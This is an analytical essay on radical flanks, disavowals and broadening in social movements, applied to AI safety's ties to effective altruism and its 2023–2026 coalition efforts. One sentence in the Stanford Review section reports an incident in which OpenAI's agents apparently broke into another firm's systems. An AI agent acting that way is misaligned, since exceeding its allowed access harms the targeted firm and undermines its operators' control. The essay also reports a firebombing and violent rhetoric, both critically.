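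Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) studied much more violent conflicts. They looked at 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They found no direct effect on success from having an armed group fight for the same cause. But campaigns with such a group attracted fewer participants, and smaller campaigns were less likely to win. In their case studies, violence seems to have hurt the 1988 uprising in Burma, while in South Africa in the 1980s it both helped and hurt. The link with participation may not be causal, because people tend to take up arms where the state is most brutal, and brutality also keeps peaceful protesters at home.

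### Radical tactics and radical aims

A group can be radical in its tactics or its aims, and records of real movements rarely allow researchers to separate the two. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg separated them by using invented groups in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022). Participants read about a group whose tactics and aims varied at random, then about a moderate group whose description was the same for everyone.

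In the animal rights experiment, with 1,116 Americans, the first group wanted either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals for food. It either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and doused delivery trucks with blood and entrails. In the climate experiment, with 1,656 people, the group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The radical version of the group damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

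The table shows average support for the second, moderate group.

| First group's aims | First group peaceful | First group radical in tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Animal rights (scale of 1 to 7), moderate aims | 4.90 | 5.32 |
| Animal rights, radical aims | 5.12 | 5.17 |
| Climate (100-point scale), moderate aims | 68.4 | 73.5 |
| Climate, radical aims | 70.2 | 72.8 |

Averaged over both kinds of aims, radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.24 points in the first experiment and 3.84 in the second. Dividing by the spread of the answers puts the two on a common scale:

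0.24 ÷ 1.70 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

3.84 ÷ 27.8 ≈ 0.14 standard deviations

This is a small gain. Support for the animal rights group fell by almost a full point when it used radical tactics, four times what the moderates gained. Radical aims lowered support for that group by nearly two points but had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. Simpson and his coauthors suspect that outsiders learn more from what a group has done than from what it says it wants.

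The moderates' gain also didn't extend to support for the cause. Participants who had read about radical tactics were neither more nor less willing to eat less meat or support climate policies.

Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which encourages comparison. The moderates never disowned the radicals, and no opponent claimed that the two groups were the same. Simpson and colleagues expect that a disavowal would strengthen the positive effect and that opponents could reverse it by successfully linking the groups, but they tested neither prediction.

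Other experiments suggest that the positive effect is unreliable. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation*, a preprint about an experiment with 8,001 French citizens, found no gain for a moderate group. Blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure also reduced support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with different results. A radical flank raised support for the moderates in a British campus dispute over sustainable catering, but in an American one over fracking it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes smaller experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 Britons, in which extreme tactics made people think less of the activists but did not change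 support for the wider movement.

Radicals reliably make themselves less popular. Their effect on moderates is small, varies from study to study, and depends more on the radicals' tactics than on their aims.

### Just Stop Oil and its neighbors

The best test on a real campaign comes from Britain, where Just Stop Oil, a group that demanded an end to new oil and gas licenses, blocked the M25 motorway around London from November 7 to 11, 2022, by climbing onto its gantries. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) analyzed YouGov polls of the same 1,415 people before and after the protests. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much older and more moderate organization, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. Support tended to increase more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil.

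The protest explains only part of that rise. In an early report on the surveys, Social Change Lab, the research group that commissioned them, estimated that each extra point of awareness went with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose from 2.71 to 2.92, which would account for

0.09 × (2.92 − 2.71) ≈ 0.02 points

of an average increase of 0.06, or about a third. Most of the rest probably came from COP27, a United Nations climate summit that opened the day before the blockade. The summit might even explain the link with awareness, since people who followed the news closely would have heard about both. Social Change Lab answers that awareness of Just Stop Oil didn't go with more support for climate policies, as it should have if climate news in general were responsible. This is a fair reply, though coverage of a summit could improve people's opinion of a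 familiar charity without changing their minds about policy.

Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) review the whole campaign in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* and say that surveys around real events support the flank effect only "to a very small extent". They also show how Conservatives used the group against Labour. Labour opposed new licenses, and the Conservative energy secretary, Grant Shapps, called the party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Labour's leader, Keir Starmer, had dismissed the activists as "pathetic", but the businessman Dale Vince had given money to both Labour and Just Stop Oil, so Conservatives could point to a real tie. Labour still won the 2024 election by a landslide.

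### SANE's purge in 1960

SANE, the antinuclear group that later merged with the freeze campaign, faced a more dangerous accusation, that of communist ties. On May 19, 1960, it drew close to 20,000 people to a rally against nuclear tests at Madison Square Garden in New York, where Eleanor Roosevelt spoke. Shortly before the rally, a Senate subcommittee on internal security had questioned its organizer, Henry Abrams, who refused to say whether he was a communist. Norman Cousins, SANE's co-chair and a well-known magazine editor, privately asked Abrams the same question and dismissed him when he wouldn't answer.

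That didn't satisfy Thomas Dodd, the Connecticut Democrat who led the inquiry. On May 25 he told the Senate that communists had infiltrated SANE's local chapters. He praised Cousins and called on the leaders to purge the organization. Within days the board declared that followers of communist or other totalitarian doctrine were not welcome as members. It then required the chapters to accept this rule in new charters.

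About half of the chapters in the New York area refused and left. The chemist Linus Pauling, SANE's most famous scientific supporter, withdrew his sponsorship, and Robert Gilmore, a leading pacifist, quit the board. Many of those who left were non-communists who objected to a political test for membership, or to a senator setting it.

The investigation went on regardless. Dodd's subcommittee summoned more than two dozen other people connected with SANE, and questioned Pauling about who had helped him collect scientists' signatures against testing. But Cousins kept his access to the government, and in 1962 and 1963 he carried messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Kennedy might not have trusted him with this role if SANE had defied the Senate, though nobody can show that. In 1963 Dodd cosponsored a Senate resolution in favor of banning tests in the atmosphere,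 but he changed his mind more because of the Cuban missile crisis and fears about fallout than because of SANE's membership rules.

Women Strike for Peace, which some women from SANE helped to start in 1961, took the opposite course. The House Un-American Activities Committee summoned its members in December 1962 and asked Dagmar Wilson, a founder, whether she would let communists hold leading positions. She said she had no way to prevent it and wouldn't want to. Supporters brought babies and handed bouquets to the witnesses, and newspapers mocked the committee. The case shows that a group could survive refusing to disown anyone, though SANE might not have got away with the same answer in 1960. Middle-class mothers were an awkward target, and the fear of communists at home had weakened by 1962.

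### The CIO expels eleven unions

The Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), which had unionized the car, steel and electrical industries in the 1930s, carried out a far larger purge. Communists had been among its best organizers and led several of its unions. In 1947 Congress passed the Taft-Hartley Act, which denied unions the services of the federal labor board unless their officers swore they were not communists. The CIO's president, Philip Murray, resisted a purge until 1948, when the communist-led unions opposed the Marshall Plan and backed Henry Wallace for president against Harry Truman.

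The CIO expelled two unions at its convention in November 1949, including the United Electrical Workers, one of its largest. After internal trials, it expelled nine more in 1950. Together the eleven had roughly a million members, perhaps a fifth of the CIO's total. The charge that their leaders followed the Communist Party line was partly true, since several leaders had reversed their views on the Second World War as soon as Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. But most of the unions' members weren't communists and had joined for better pay.

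The expulsions secured the CIO's place in Truman's coalition and removed one obstacle to its merger with the more conservative American Federation of Labor in 1955. But the attacks continued. Congress kept the Taft-Hartley Act and in 1954 passed another law against "communist-infiltrated" unions. Employers in the South went on calling CIO organizers communists because they objected to unions themselves, particularly those that Black and white workers joined together.

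The CIO also lost much of the expelled unions' strength in organizing and bargaining. It set up a new electrical union, which spent years competing with the expelled one for the same workers. The expelled tobacco workers' union had organized thousands of Black workers in North Carolina. In *Left Out* (2003), the sociologists Judith Stepan-Norris and Maurice Zeitlin examined local contracts in California and found that communist-led unions had generally won workers more power against management than their rivals.

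### When a disavowal can work

SANE and the CIO kept the goodwill of politicians who were already inclined to deal with them, but couldn't appease opponents of arms control or unions. Whether a disavowal persuades someone depends on three conditions, which follow from what that person knows and wants.

In Simpson's experiments, moderate groups benefited from comparison with radical ones, so observers must be able to tell the groups apart. The CIO could publish a list of the unions it had expelled. SANE had a harder task because communists seldom identified themselves, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had removed them all.

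Money and staff must also differ in the way the statement implies, because words are cheap. Suppose that 95 percent of truly independent organizations would deny a tie when asked, and so would 90 percent of those that have one. A denial then multiplies the odds that an organization is independent by

0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

which is next to nothing. Now suppose a reporter finds a shared donor, and that such a donor turns up for 80 percent of organizations with a tie and 20 percent of those without. The odds of independence fall to a quarter of what they were:

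0.20 ÷ 0.80 = 0.25

The numbers are invented, but discovering an organization's ties to the founders will outweigh its denial whenever nearly every organization denies having ties and few independent ones have any to find. The CIO was believable because it gave up a million members.

Finally, separation works only if opponents have little to gain by continuing to use the old label. In a 2002 paper, the political scientist Devashree Gupta modeled a game in which moderates decide whether to separate from radicals and the authorities then decide whether to make concessions. Moderates who separate get the concessions for themselves if the authorities are willing to make them, but if strong authorities refuse, they suppress the whole movement and the moderates have lost their allies for nothing. Planned Parenthood had the same difficulty when it broke with Margaret Sanger, because her loudest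 critics mostly wanted to end abortion.

### Anthropic and the tracing of ties

Anthropic's leaders have publicly distanced themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, told Wired in March 2025 that she was no expert on the subject and didn't identify with the term, which she thought was somewhat outdated. Her brother Dario also denies being a member, although Khaleej Times notes that people regard him as a key figure in the movement's early days.

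Anthropic's ties to effective altruism are easy to document. Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, cofounded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic. Dario Amodei was an early signer of the Giving What We Can pledge. Sam Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 for non-voting shares, which the bankruptcy estate sold in 2024.

A listener would take Daniela Amodei's remark to mean that she had little to do with effective altruism, but she is married to one of its best-known figures. None of this shows that effective altruists control the company or that either Amodei lied, since people can leave a movement. But the founders would have left critics less to uncover if they had said how much the movement influenced them and where they now disagree with it.

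By the fall of 2026, opponents were looking for such ties throughout the field. The Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, alleged that effective altruists had used OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, in which the company's agents broke into another firm's systems, in a premeditated campaign to slow AI down. It traced the donors, former employers, web forum accounts, marriages and a past romance of people at organizations that had investigated the incident or supported a letter by AI company employees.

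Many of the individual facts are right. METR did begin inside the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, has long had ties to effective altruism, and the same few donors do appear behind many of the groups. Others are wrong or misleading:

- The article says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. He cofounded it, but the physicist Max Tegmark is its president.
- It calls Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, an effective altruist. Crawford is better known for promoting faster technological progress, which is an odd cause for someone in a plot to slow it.
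- It mentions that Page Hedley, a leader of one of the groups behind the letter, worked at a philanthropy that had received $17.9 million from FTX's charitable fund. By the Review's own dates he arrived in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.

The conclusion doesn't follow even from the accurate facts. The Review observes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation from Anthropic. This shows that he had prepared his announcement with a reporter, as people who resign in protest often do. It isn't evidence of who planned what in July, and shared donors, employers and spouses don't prove coordination either.

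Anthropic's disavowals don't meet these conditions well. Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* that most of the public's reaction to effective altruists is "Who are you guys?" Such people may first hear of the connection through a denial. Those who do know the label can look up Karnofsky and find the connection themselves. The administration would also still have reasons to attack Anthropic whatever the company said about philosophy, since the administration opposes strict regulation and Anthropic has asked for a slower pace. A disavowal could still reassure a wavering legislator or business customer, but they are also the people most likely to check whether it is true.

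### The attack on Sam Altman's house

Disowning violence is simpler. Between 3 and 4 a.m. on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside the company's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. According to Transformer, officers reportedly found in his backpack a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of AI destroying humanity. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at the house, but they reportedly had no connection to him.

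Moreno-Gama had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group that wants to halt development of the most advanced AI. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also condemned the attack, while many people with no link to the field celebrated it on social media.

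PauseAI's statement meets the first two conditions fairly well. People can easily tell a lawful protest from a firebombing, and posting on an open server doesn't make someone an employee or a donor. PauseAI can't control whether opponents accept the distinction.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, had already parted ways with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, a little over two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced in which he said that people should go to the AI labs and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut the labs down. In disavowing him, the Center lost an employee it had just chosen, though Sherman went on campaigning under other names.

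No study has measured how the attack affected support for AI safety. Pew's yearly survey, conducted about two months later, found little change in the public's overall concern about AI, but too much else happened in the year between surveys to isolate the attack's effect. The experiments on property damage don't settle the question either, because they described organized groups that had chosen their tactics, whereas the person accused of this attack is alleged to have acted alone. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before giving them a political outlet. That is possible, but one case can't establish it, and millions of people have heard the same warnings without hurting anyone.

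### Radicals or moderates

To apply this research to effective altruists, we need to know whether they are AI safety's radicals or its moderates. Haines's *Radical Flank Effects* defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics seem to outsiders, so the answer depends on who is judging. A former Biden official, quoted in Politico and later in Transformer, said that Silicon Valley puts effective altruists "one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren", while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

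Effective altruists are moderates in their tactics. They write reports, fund research, advise officials and take jobs at AI companies. Some critics think they are far too comfortable at those companies. Daniel Filan of METR has compared the situation to the three biggest oil companies all having been founded by people worried about climate change. Compared with protesters who want to shut the labs down, effective altruists are the respectable alternative, and a positive flank effect would benefit them. Disowning them would then mean giving up people cautious officials may find easiest to deal with.

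Effective altruists' beliefs seem radical to many outsiders, who find it strange to worry about digital minds or the suffering of shrimp. Simpson's results suggest that these beliefs alone should neither help nor hurt other groups much, because radical aims didn't change support for the moderates. If so, a union or a parents' group could campaign for AI rules alongside effective altruists without having to denounce them. But the experiments used invented groups, none of which had a convicted donor or a president attacking it by name.

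Effective altruists also differ from most radical flanks because they fund much of the movement. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on radical flanks, argues that weak flanks make a movement's center look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and muddle its message. Its examples include militant groups such as Hamas, so the argument may not apply to a network of grantmakers. If it does, effective altruists would hurt the rest of the movement more than a few dozen street protesters do, because of their money and positions, and a public statement disowning them would change neither. A union that takes no money from them can truthfully say so, but a research group that lives on grants from Coefficient Giving would have to find other donors first.

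## What a comparison of these cases can and cannot prove

A movement's success after broadening does not show that broadening caused it. Tobacco control, for example, found doctors and parents to speak for it, and the adult smoking rate has since fallen by more than three-quarters. Someone who wants AI safety to move beyond effective altruism can cite this as a precedent, but smoking may have declined for other reasons.

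### The movements nobody remembers

Historians mostly write about movements that became large. Amenta and his coauthors (2010) reviewed research on what movements achieve in politics and observed that it consists mainly of case studies of the largest ones. They also report that some scholars credit movements with most important political change, while others think movements rarely have much influence.

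To learn whether broadening helps, we would also need to know about the movements that failed. Suppose 100 movements start with a stigmatized founding group, half of them broaden, and five in each half succeed. The success rate is 10 percent either way, so broadening makes no difference. But someone who studied only the five famous movements that broadened and succeeded would find a success rate of 100 percent.

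A somewhat better approach is to choose movements that broadened, whether or not they won. That sample would include the nuclear freeze, which never became policy, and Lucy Page Gaston's Anti-Cigarette League, which lost despite having respectable allies. It would still leave out movements that won while staying narrow, and those that invited outsiders but attracted none.

The sociologists Doug McAdam and Hilary Boudet avoided this problem by choosing their cases before they knew whether anyone had protested. They studied 20 American communities with proposals for large energy projects that federal regulators considered a significant environmental risk, so all 20 had something to protest about. In *Movement Emergence and Success*, McAdam uses the study to support his warning that sustained movements are "exceedingly rare". Nobody seems to have made a similar list of movements with discredited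 founders.

Theories of social movements don't fill the gap. Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunity* that scholars developed the three main ones to explain how movements emerge and grow, so they explain little about results. Something that draws a crowd may not help pass a law, as the freeze campaign's organizers found.

### Oil spills, cancer studies and Gorbachev

Even in a well-chosen case, it is hard to tell what caused what. In *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change*, Nathanson (1999) gives an example from the sociologist Mario Diani in which a city bans smoking in restaurants after nonsmokers campaign for a ban. The campaign may have caused the ban, but politicians who already wanted one may have encouraged the campaign, or growing worry about health may have produced both.

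A movement's broadening and its success are especially likely to share a cause, because the events that bring in newcomers often influence politicians as well. The 1969 Santa Barbara oil spill alarmed both students and senators. The 1950 studies linking smoking to cancer gave doctors a reason to speak out and smokers a reason to quit. The nuclear freeze campaign presents a different problem, because Mikhail Gorbachev's rise offers a separate explanation for the arms treaties.

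Dates can rule out some explanations. Earth Day can't have caused a law that Congress passed four months earlier. Occasionally chance provides something close to an experiment, as the rain did on Earth Day. Statistical adjustment is less convincing. In 1981 the economist Kenneth Warner adjusted for cigarette taxes and news about health risks, and concluded that both falling consumption and new smoking restrictions probably reflected a "nonsmoking ethos". Nathanson credits the nonsmokers' movement with creating that ethos, but a general enthusiasm for healthy living might have created it instead.

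Other countries can suggest what would have happened without a particular movement. France passed laws on tobacco advertising and public smoking in 1976 and 1990, yet Nathanson saw relatively little change in the French culture of smoking by the late 1990s. This hints that legislation alone didn't change American attitudes, though the two countries differ in too many ways to tell what else did. For abortion, even a rough comparison isn't possible, because no similar country had a right-to-life movement of the same size without evangelicals.

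### Smoking and guns

Nathanson compared tobacco control with gun control, a movement that had done less well, because the two had started in similar circumstances. Millions of Americans owned guns or smoked cigarettes, and films had made both glamorous. President Kennedy's assassination and the surgeon general's report on smoking came less than two months apart, and each created pressure for new laws. Both movements took shape in the late 1960s and the 1970s against rich, well-connected opponents.

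By the mid-1990s, the movements against smoking and for gun control had achieved very different results. More than 500 communities had restricted smoking, and the share of Americans who thought smoking endangered nonsmokers had risen from 46 percent in 1974 to 81 percent in 1987. Gun control advocates had won the federal Brady Act in 1993 and a federal ban on assault weapons in 1994. But Americans still owned about 192 million guns, and 42 percent of respondents in a 1993 Gallup poll thought that having a gun made a home safer. Since 1986, 22 states had made it easier to carry a concealed weapon.

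Nathanson attributes the difference to three things:

- **A credible threat.** People have to find a danger believable, which depends less on science than one might expect. Many accepted that secondhand smoke was harmful well before researchers had shown it. Gun control advocates had to persuade people who thought of guns as protection.
- **Varied organizations.** Tobacco control had cautious health charities as well as nonsmokers' groups that were willing to offend people, and the American Lung Association quietly supported the latter. Gun control had no ally of that size and respectability until police organizations fell out with the National Rifle Association (NRA) in the 1980s. One activist told Nathanson's team that people had ignored "liberal preachers" like him but listened to a local police officer.
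- **Political openings that coincide with an opponent's weakness.** As the South elected more Republicans, Democrats from tobacco states lost the committee chairs they had used to protect the industry. The NRA had a large, loyal membership, whereas smokers' rights groups were little more than a front for the cigarette companies.

The political scientist Kristin Goss asked instead why gun control had never become a mass movement, even though large majorities had long supported stricter gun laws. In *Disarmed* (2006), she looked for the answer mainly in the gun control side's own resources and choices. Her Scholars Strategy Network summary, *America's Missing Popular Movement for Gun Control*, contrasts the NRA's three to four million members with the tens of thousands who followed gun control groups. Foundations were wary of the subject, and the women's federations that might have supplied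 members had declined. One of them, with two million members, had spoken up for gun control in Congress in the 1930s. Advocates also angered gun owners by lobbying for handgun bans before building local support, and they kept changing their account of the problem.

Goss and Nathanson seem to disagree about the NRA, partly because they are explaining different things. Nathanson writes that opportunities for gun control depended almost wholly on the NRA. Goss agrees that it has great political influence, but told the Duke Sanford School of Public Policy that it wasn't the reason the movement had failed to catch on. A powerful lobby can block a bill without stopping people from joining the other side. The tobacco companies were also powerful, and people still organized against them.

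Two cases can't tell us which of these factors mattered. If tobacco control had all three of Nathanson's advantages and gun control had none, then any one of them, any pair or all three together could explain the outcome, which makes

2³ − 1 = 7

explanations that fit equally well. Adding Goss's factors makes the number larger. Nathanson does have some evidence from within the gun control movement. The shootings of President Reagan, John Lennon and the pope in 1980 and 1981 caused an outcry, but the next federal gun law, in 1986, loosened the rules. The Brady Act passed after the police had changed sides. This makes a good case that allies mattered more than outrage, though the NRA was also making mistakes by then.

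Gun control and tobacco control may not have started from positions as similar as Nathanson thought. Many gun owners believe a gun protects their family, and guns, unlike cigarettes, are the subject of a constitutional amendment. She admits that judging both movements by what their activists wanted favors tobacco control, whose activists agreed more about their goals. She left out some measures on which tobacco control might have done worse, such as tobacco taxes.

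How a case is judged also depends on when it is judged. Goss's work suggested that appeals to protect children recruited people best, and new groups formed around that appeal after the school shooting in Newtown in December 2012. By 2015 a gun control movement had emerged, as the title of Gun Culture 2.0's *Kristin Goss on the No Longer Missing Movement for Gun Control* (2015) indicates. In June 2022 Congress passed its first major gun law in almost thirty years, in the same week that the Supreme Court struck down New York's limits on carrying handguns.

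### Scoring movements and polling scholars

Some researchers have tried to improve on comparisons of two cases by studying more movements with the same method. The Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to extend moral concern to animals and other beings, has done this for British antislavery, Fair Trade and several others. Its reports separate the history from the strategic lessons, so readers can check the lessons against the history. In *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, Harris (2021) treats a movement's success as only weak evidence that its tactics worked. He aims to establish which causes were present, without estimating how much each contributed.

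The institute's work shows why a lesson from one case needs checking against others. Its study of the antiabortion movement suggested that an alliance with the leaders of an established group can bring in substantial resources, as the alliance with the Catholic bishops did. Its next study, of the campaign against the death penalty, found that religious leaders may formally support a campaign while they and their congregations do little to help it.

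The institute then compared all the movements together, ranking the lessons that recurred by the strength of their evidence. Harris (2021), in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*, also scored each movement on 43 measures and looked for correlations between them. That many measures make

43 × 42 ÷ 2 = 903

pairs. If none of them were really related, testing every pair at the usual 5 percent cutoff would still produce about 45 significant results. Harris didn't test every pair, and used the statistics only as one aid to judgment, which is about as much as they can bear.

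Harris concludes that change is more likely when credible professionals call for it before a movement tries to involve the wider public. Tobacco control fits this, and so does British antislavery, which had members of Parliament leading it early on. American abolitionists began with mass persuasion and took much longer. But slaveholders were also far more powerful in American than in British politics, which alone could explain the delay.

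Harris also warns against copying movements that differ in important ways. Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, modeled its protests on those of the suffragettes and the civil rights movement, whose members were demanding their own rights. After three years it had arguably achieved one of its three goals. AI safety also differs from most of the historical cases because an AI catastrophe hasn't happened. Doctors could count lung cancer deaths, but nobody can do an equivalent study for AI. The nuclear freeze is closer in this respect, but governments owned the weapons, while private companies build the most advanced AI.

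Social Change Lab, the group behind the Just Stop Oil polls, rates how important a factor seems separately from how good the evidence for it is, according to Commons Library's *Protest Movements*. *What makes a protest movement successful*, by Ozden and Glover, reports a large body of evidence that nonviolence and large numbers of participants help a protest movement, but weaker evidence that diverse participants do. *Do Protests Work?*, a critical review, supports the group's main claims but concludes that the group overstates how strong some of the evidence is.

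The group also helped survey 120 scholars of social movements, who have at least read about far more cases than any one study covers. In Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), they rated the ability to grow quickly in response to events as the most important organizational factor and decentralized decision-making as the least important. More than 70 percent said infighting can hold a movement back, according to Common Dreams. These answers fit the freeze better than Earth Day, which succeeded because Gaylord Nelson gave up control of it.

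Social Change Lab's *An Expert Survey on Social Movements and Protest* did not use a random sample of the field. The organizers approached about 100 academics whose work they respected or who edited leading journals. Just over half replied, so most of the 120 respondents must have come through referrals from colleagues. The respondents disagreed about whether a movement needs breadth. James Jasper called a broad and diverse constituency "not important", while Louisa Parks called it "very important". Pamela Oliver objected that the answers depend on whether a movement is a stigmatized minority or a group that people already find reasonable. James Hamilton rated every goal on one list "moderately important" to make the point that their importance can't be judged without context.

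### The cases side by side

The table includes gun control for comparison.

| Movement | Main liability | New groups | Change of message | Change of mission | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalism around 1970 | Narrow social base | Students, housewives, scientists, liberals | From wilderness to one "environmental crisis" | Added pollution and public health | Major laws, some already on the way |
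| Tobacco control | Moralizing | Doctors, nonsmokers, parents | From vice to disease, then to harm to others | Less smoking remained the goal | Smoking down from 42.4% to 9.1% of adults |
| Nuclear freeze | Suspected disloyalty | Churches, doctors, towns, Democrats | From a US moratorium to a mutual halt | Congress weakened the halt | Earlier arms talks, no freeze |
| Opposition to abortion | Sectarian identity | Evangelicals, conservatives | From natural law and rights to secular humanism | Kept the ban, dropped welfare | *Roe* overturned, with one party's support |
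| Population policy | Actual wrongdoing | Women's health advocates | From overpopulation to women's rights | Official goal replaced | Fewer quotas, some continuing abuse |
| Environmental groups since 1990 | Narrow social base | Staff and leaders of color | From nature to justice | Widened, with disputes | More diverse staff, turmoil at the Sierra Club |
| Gun control | Narrow social base | Police, doctors, mothers | From handgun bans to safety | Mostly narrower demands | Some laws, gun ownership still common |

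The most consistent pattern is that newcomers had their own reasons for joining, such as smog over their town or smoke in their office, and seldom adopted the founders' whole outlook. Such reasons weren't enough for gun control, which stayed small for decades even though police officers and mothers had strong reasons to support it. Broadening nearly always changed a movement's message, but it changed the mission much less consistently. Population policy got a new official goal, while the antiabortion movement took in millions of evangelicals and kept its central demand. The most popular movements also didn't achieve the most. Most Americans supported a nuclear freeze that never happened, and opponents of abortion overturned *Roe* without winning over the majority. Population policy is still stigmatized, which fits the expectation that stigma is hardest to shed when it comes from actual wrongdoing,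 but it is the only case of that kind.

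## AI safety's attempts to broaden since 2023

AI safety organizers mainly collected signatures from experts until around 2025, when they began looking for groups with their own reasons to worry about AI.

The Future of Life Institute has led most of these efforts. The physicist Max Tegmark chairs it, and Anthony Aguirre is its president. It belongs only partly to AI safety's founding constituency. Jaan Tallinn helped found it in 2014, and *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts to rein* (Quach, 2024) calls it friendly to effective altruism. But its largest donor has been Vitalik Buterin, who co-created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Quach reports that Elon Musk also gave it millions.

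### From a letter to a coalition

The institute convened the first three of these efforts and helped to found the fourth.

| Effort | Who signed or joined | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | More than 30,000 people, including AI researchers and Musk | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Scientists, Nobel laureates, actors, politicians and commentators | A ban until scientists agree that superintelligence is safe and the public supports it |
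| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | More than 40 organizations, including unions, faith groups and parents' groups | More than 30 principles |
| Pro-Human AI Coalition, September 2026 | More than 50 organizations in technology, policy, research and philanthropy | No single demand |

The institute produced the first two texts and then looked for people to sign them. In 2023 the signers also wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories wouldn't pause. No laboratory paused, and no government stepped in. Dawn notes that Musk later started his own AI company, and some other signers did too, according to *Yeni yapay zeka bildirisi beklenmedik kesimleri birleştirdi* (Cuthbertson, 2026).

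The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental work. A ban is easier to understand than the pause the institute proposed in 2023, which was tied to one company's model, GPT-4. The institute also found new messengers. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck could reach conservatives, and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, could reach Democrats. But a famous person's signature doesn't bring the support of an organization.

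In early January 2026 the institute sought out organizations by gathering about 90 political, religious and community leaders in New Orleans. They didn't know who else was coming until they arrived. Attack of the Fanboy's *Progressive activists and MAGA figures met in secret over AI fears*, which summarizes reporting by The Verge, also reports that the institute deliberately excluded AI companies. Technology executives had attended its best-known conference, in 2017, and one of its directors, Emilia Javorsky, thought corporate influence had dominated such discussions.

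The declaration came out of several workshops, and the coalition ratified it in New Orleans. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), gives the number of principles as 33, though Dawn reported 34. The institute presumably paid for the meeting, and it budgeted up to $8 million for a related advertising campaign in five states.

Among other things, the endorsers want labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause certain serious harms. InfoCom's *Συμμαχία ηγετών υπογράφει διακήρυξη ζητώντας όρια στην ανάπτυξη της ΤΝ* (2026) shows that the first group of principles includes the 2025 ban on superintelligence and a demand for a working off switch. The declaration therefore keeps the institute's original concern, but as one of many items.

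The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America, alongside activist groups such as PauseAI. No earlier AI safety effort had nearly this range of organizations. But it is doubtful that the declaration has reached many of their ordinary members. Most of the teachers' union's about 1.8 million members, for example, have probably never heard of it.

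The coalition that followed in September gives these newcomers little power. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it. Project Liberty's founder, the billionaire Frank McCourt, is one of the coalition's five co-founders, as is Aguirre. The Pro-Human AI Coalition names five organizations on its steering committee:

- the Future of Life Institute
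- Project Liberty
- Omidyar Network, which the founder of eBay set up
- Ergo Impact
- Mila, the Montreal research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded

Some of the money is new to AI safety, since neither McCourt nor Pierre Omidyar is known as an effective altruist. But the committee includes no union, church or parents' group.

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published a letter backed by outside groups. They work with the systems they are warning about, which gives them an authority that teachers and pastors lack. But they broaden the movement less than teachers and pastors do, because many effective altruists already work at these companies.

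### One text, several messages

Members of the coalition describe its purpose in very different ways. In Hardin's release, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace people and their families. The campaign group Ekō, on its public signature page *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), attacks billionaires such as Musk and Sam Altman and objects to enriching people who are already "filthy rich".

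This needn't be a weakness. The Catholic bishops insisted on their own wording for the nuclear freeze, which helped them reach people who distrusted peace activists. It becomes a problem when the members have to agree on a law.

On September 15 the institute put both wings on the same stage in Washington before nearly 300 people. Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and said he hoped Presidents Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Bannon spoke next and said he wanted to cut off exchanges of chips and knowledge with China and remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) found little sign of agreement between them on regulation.

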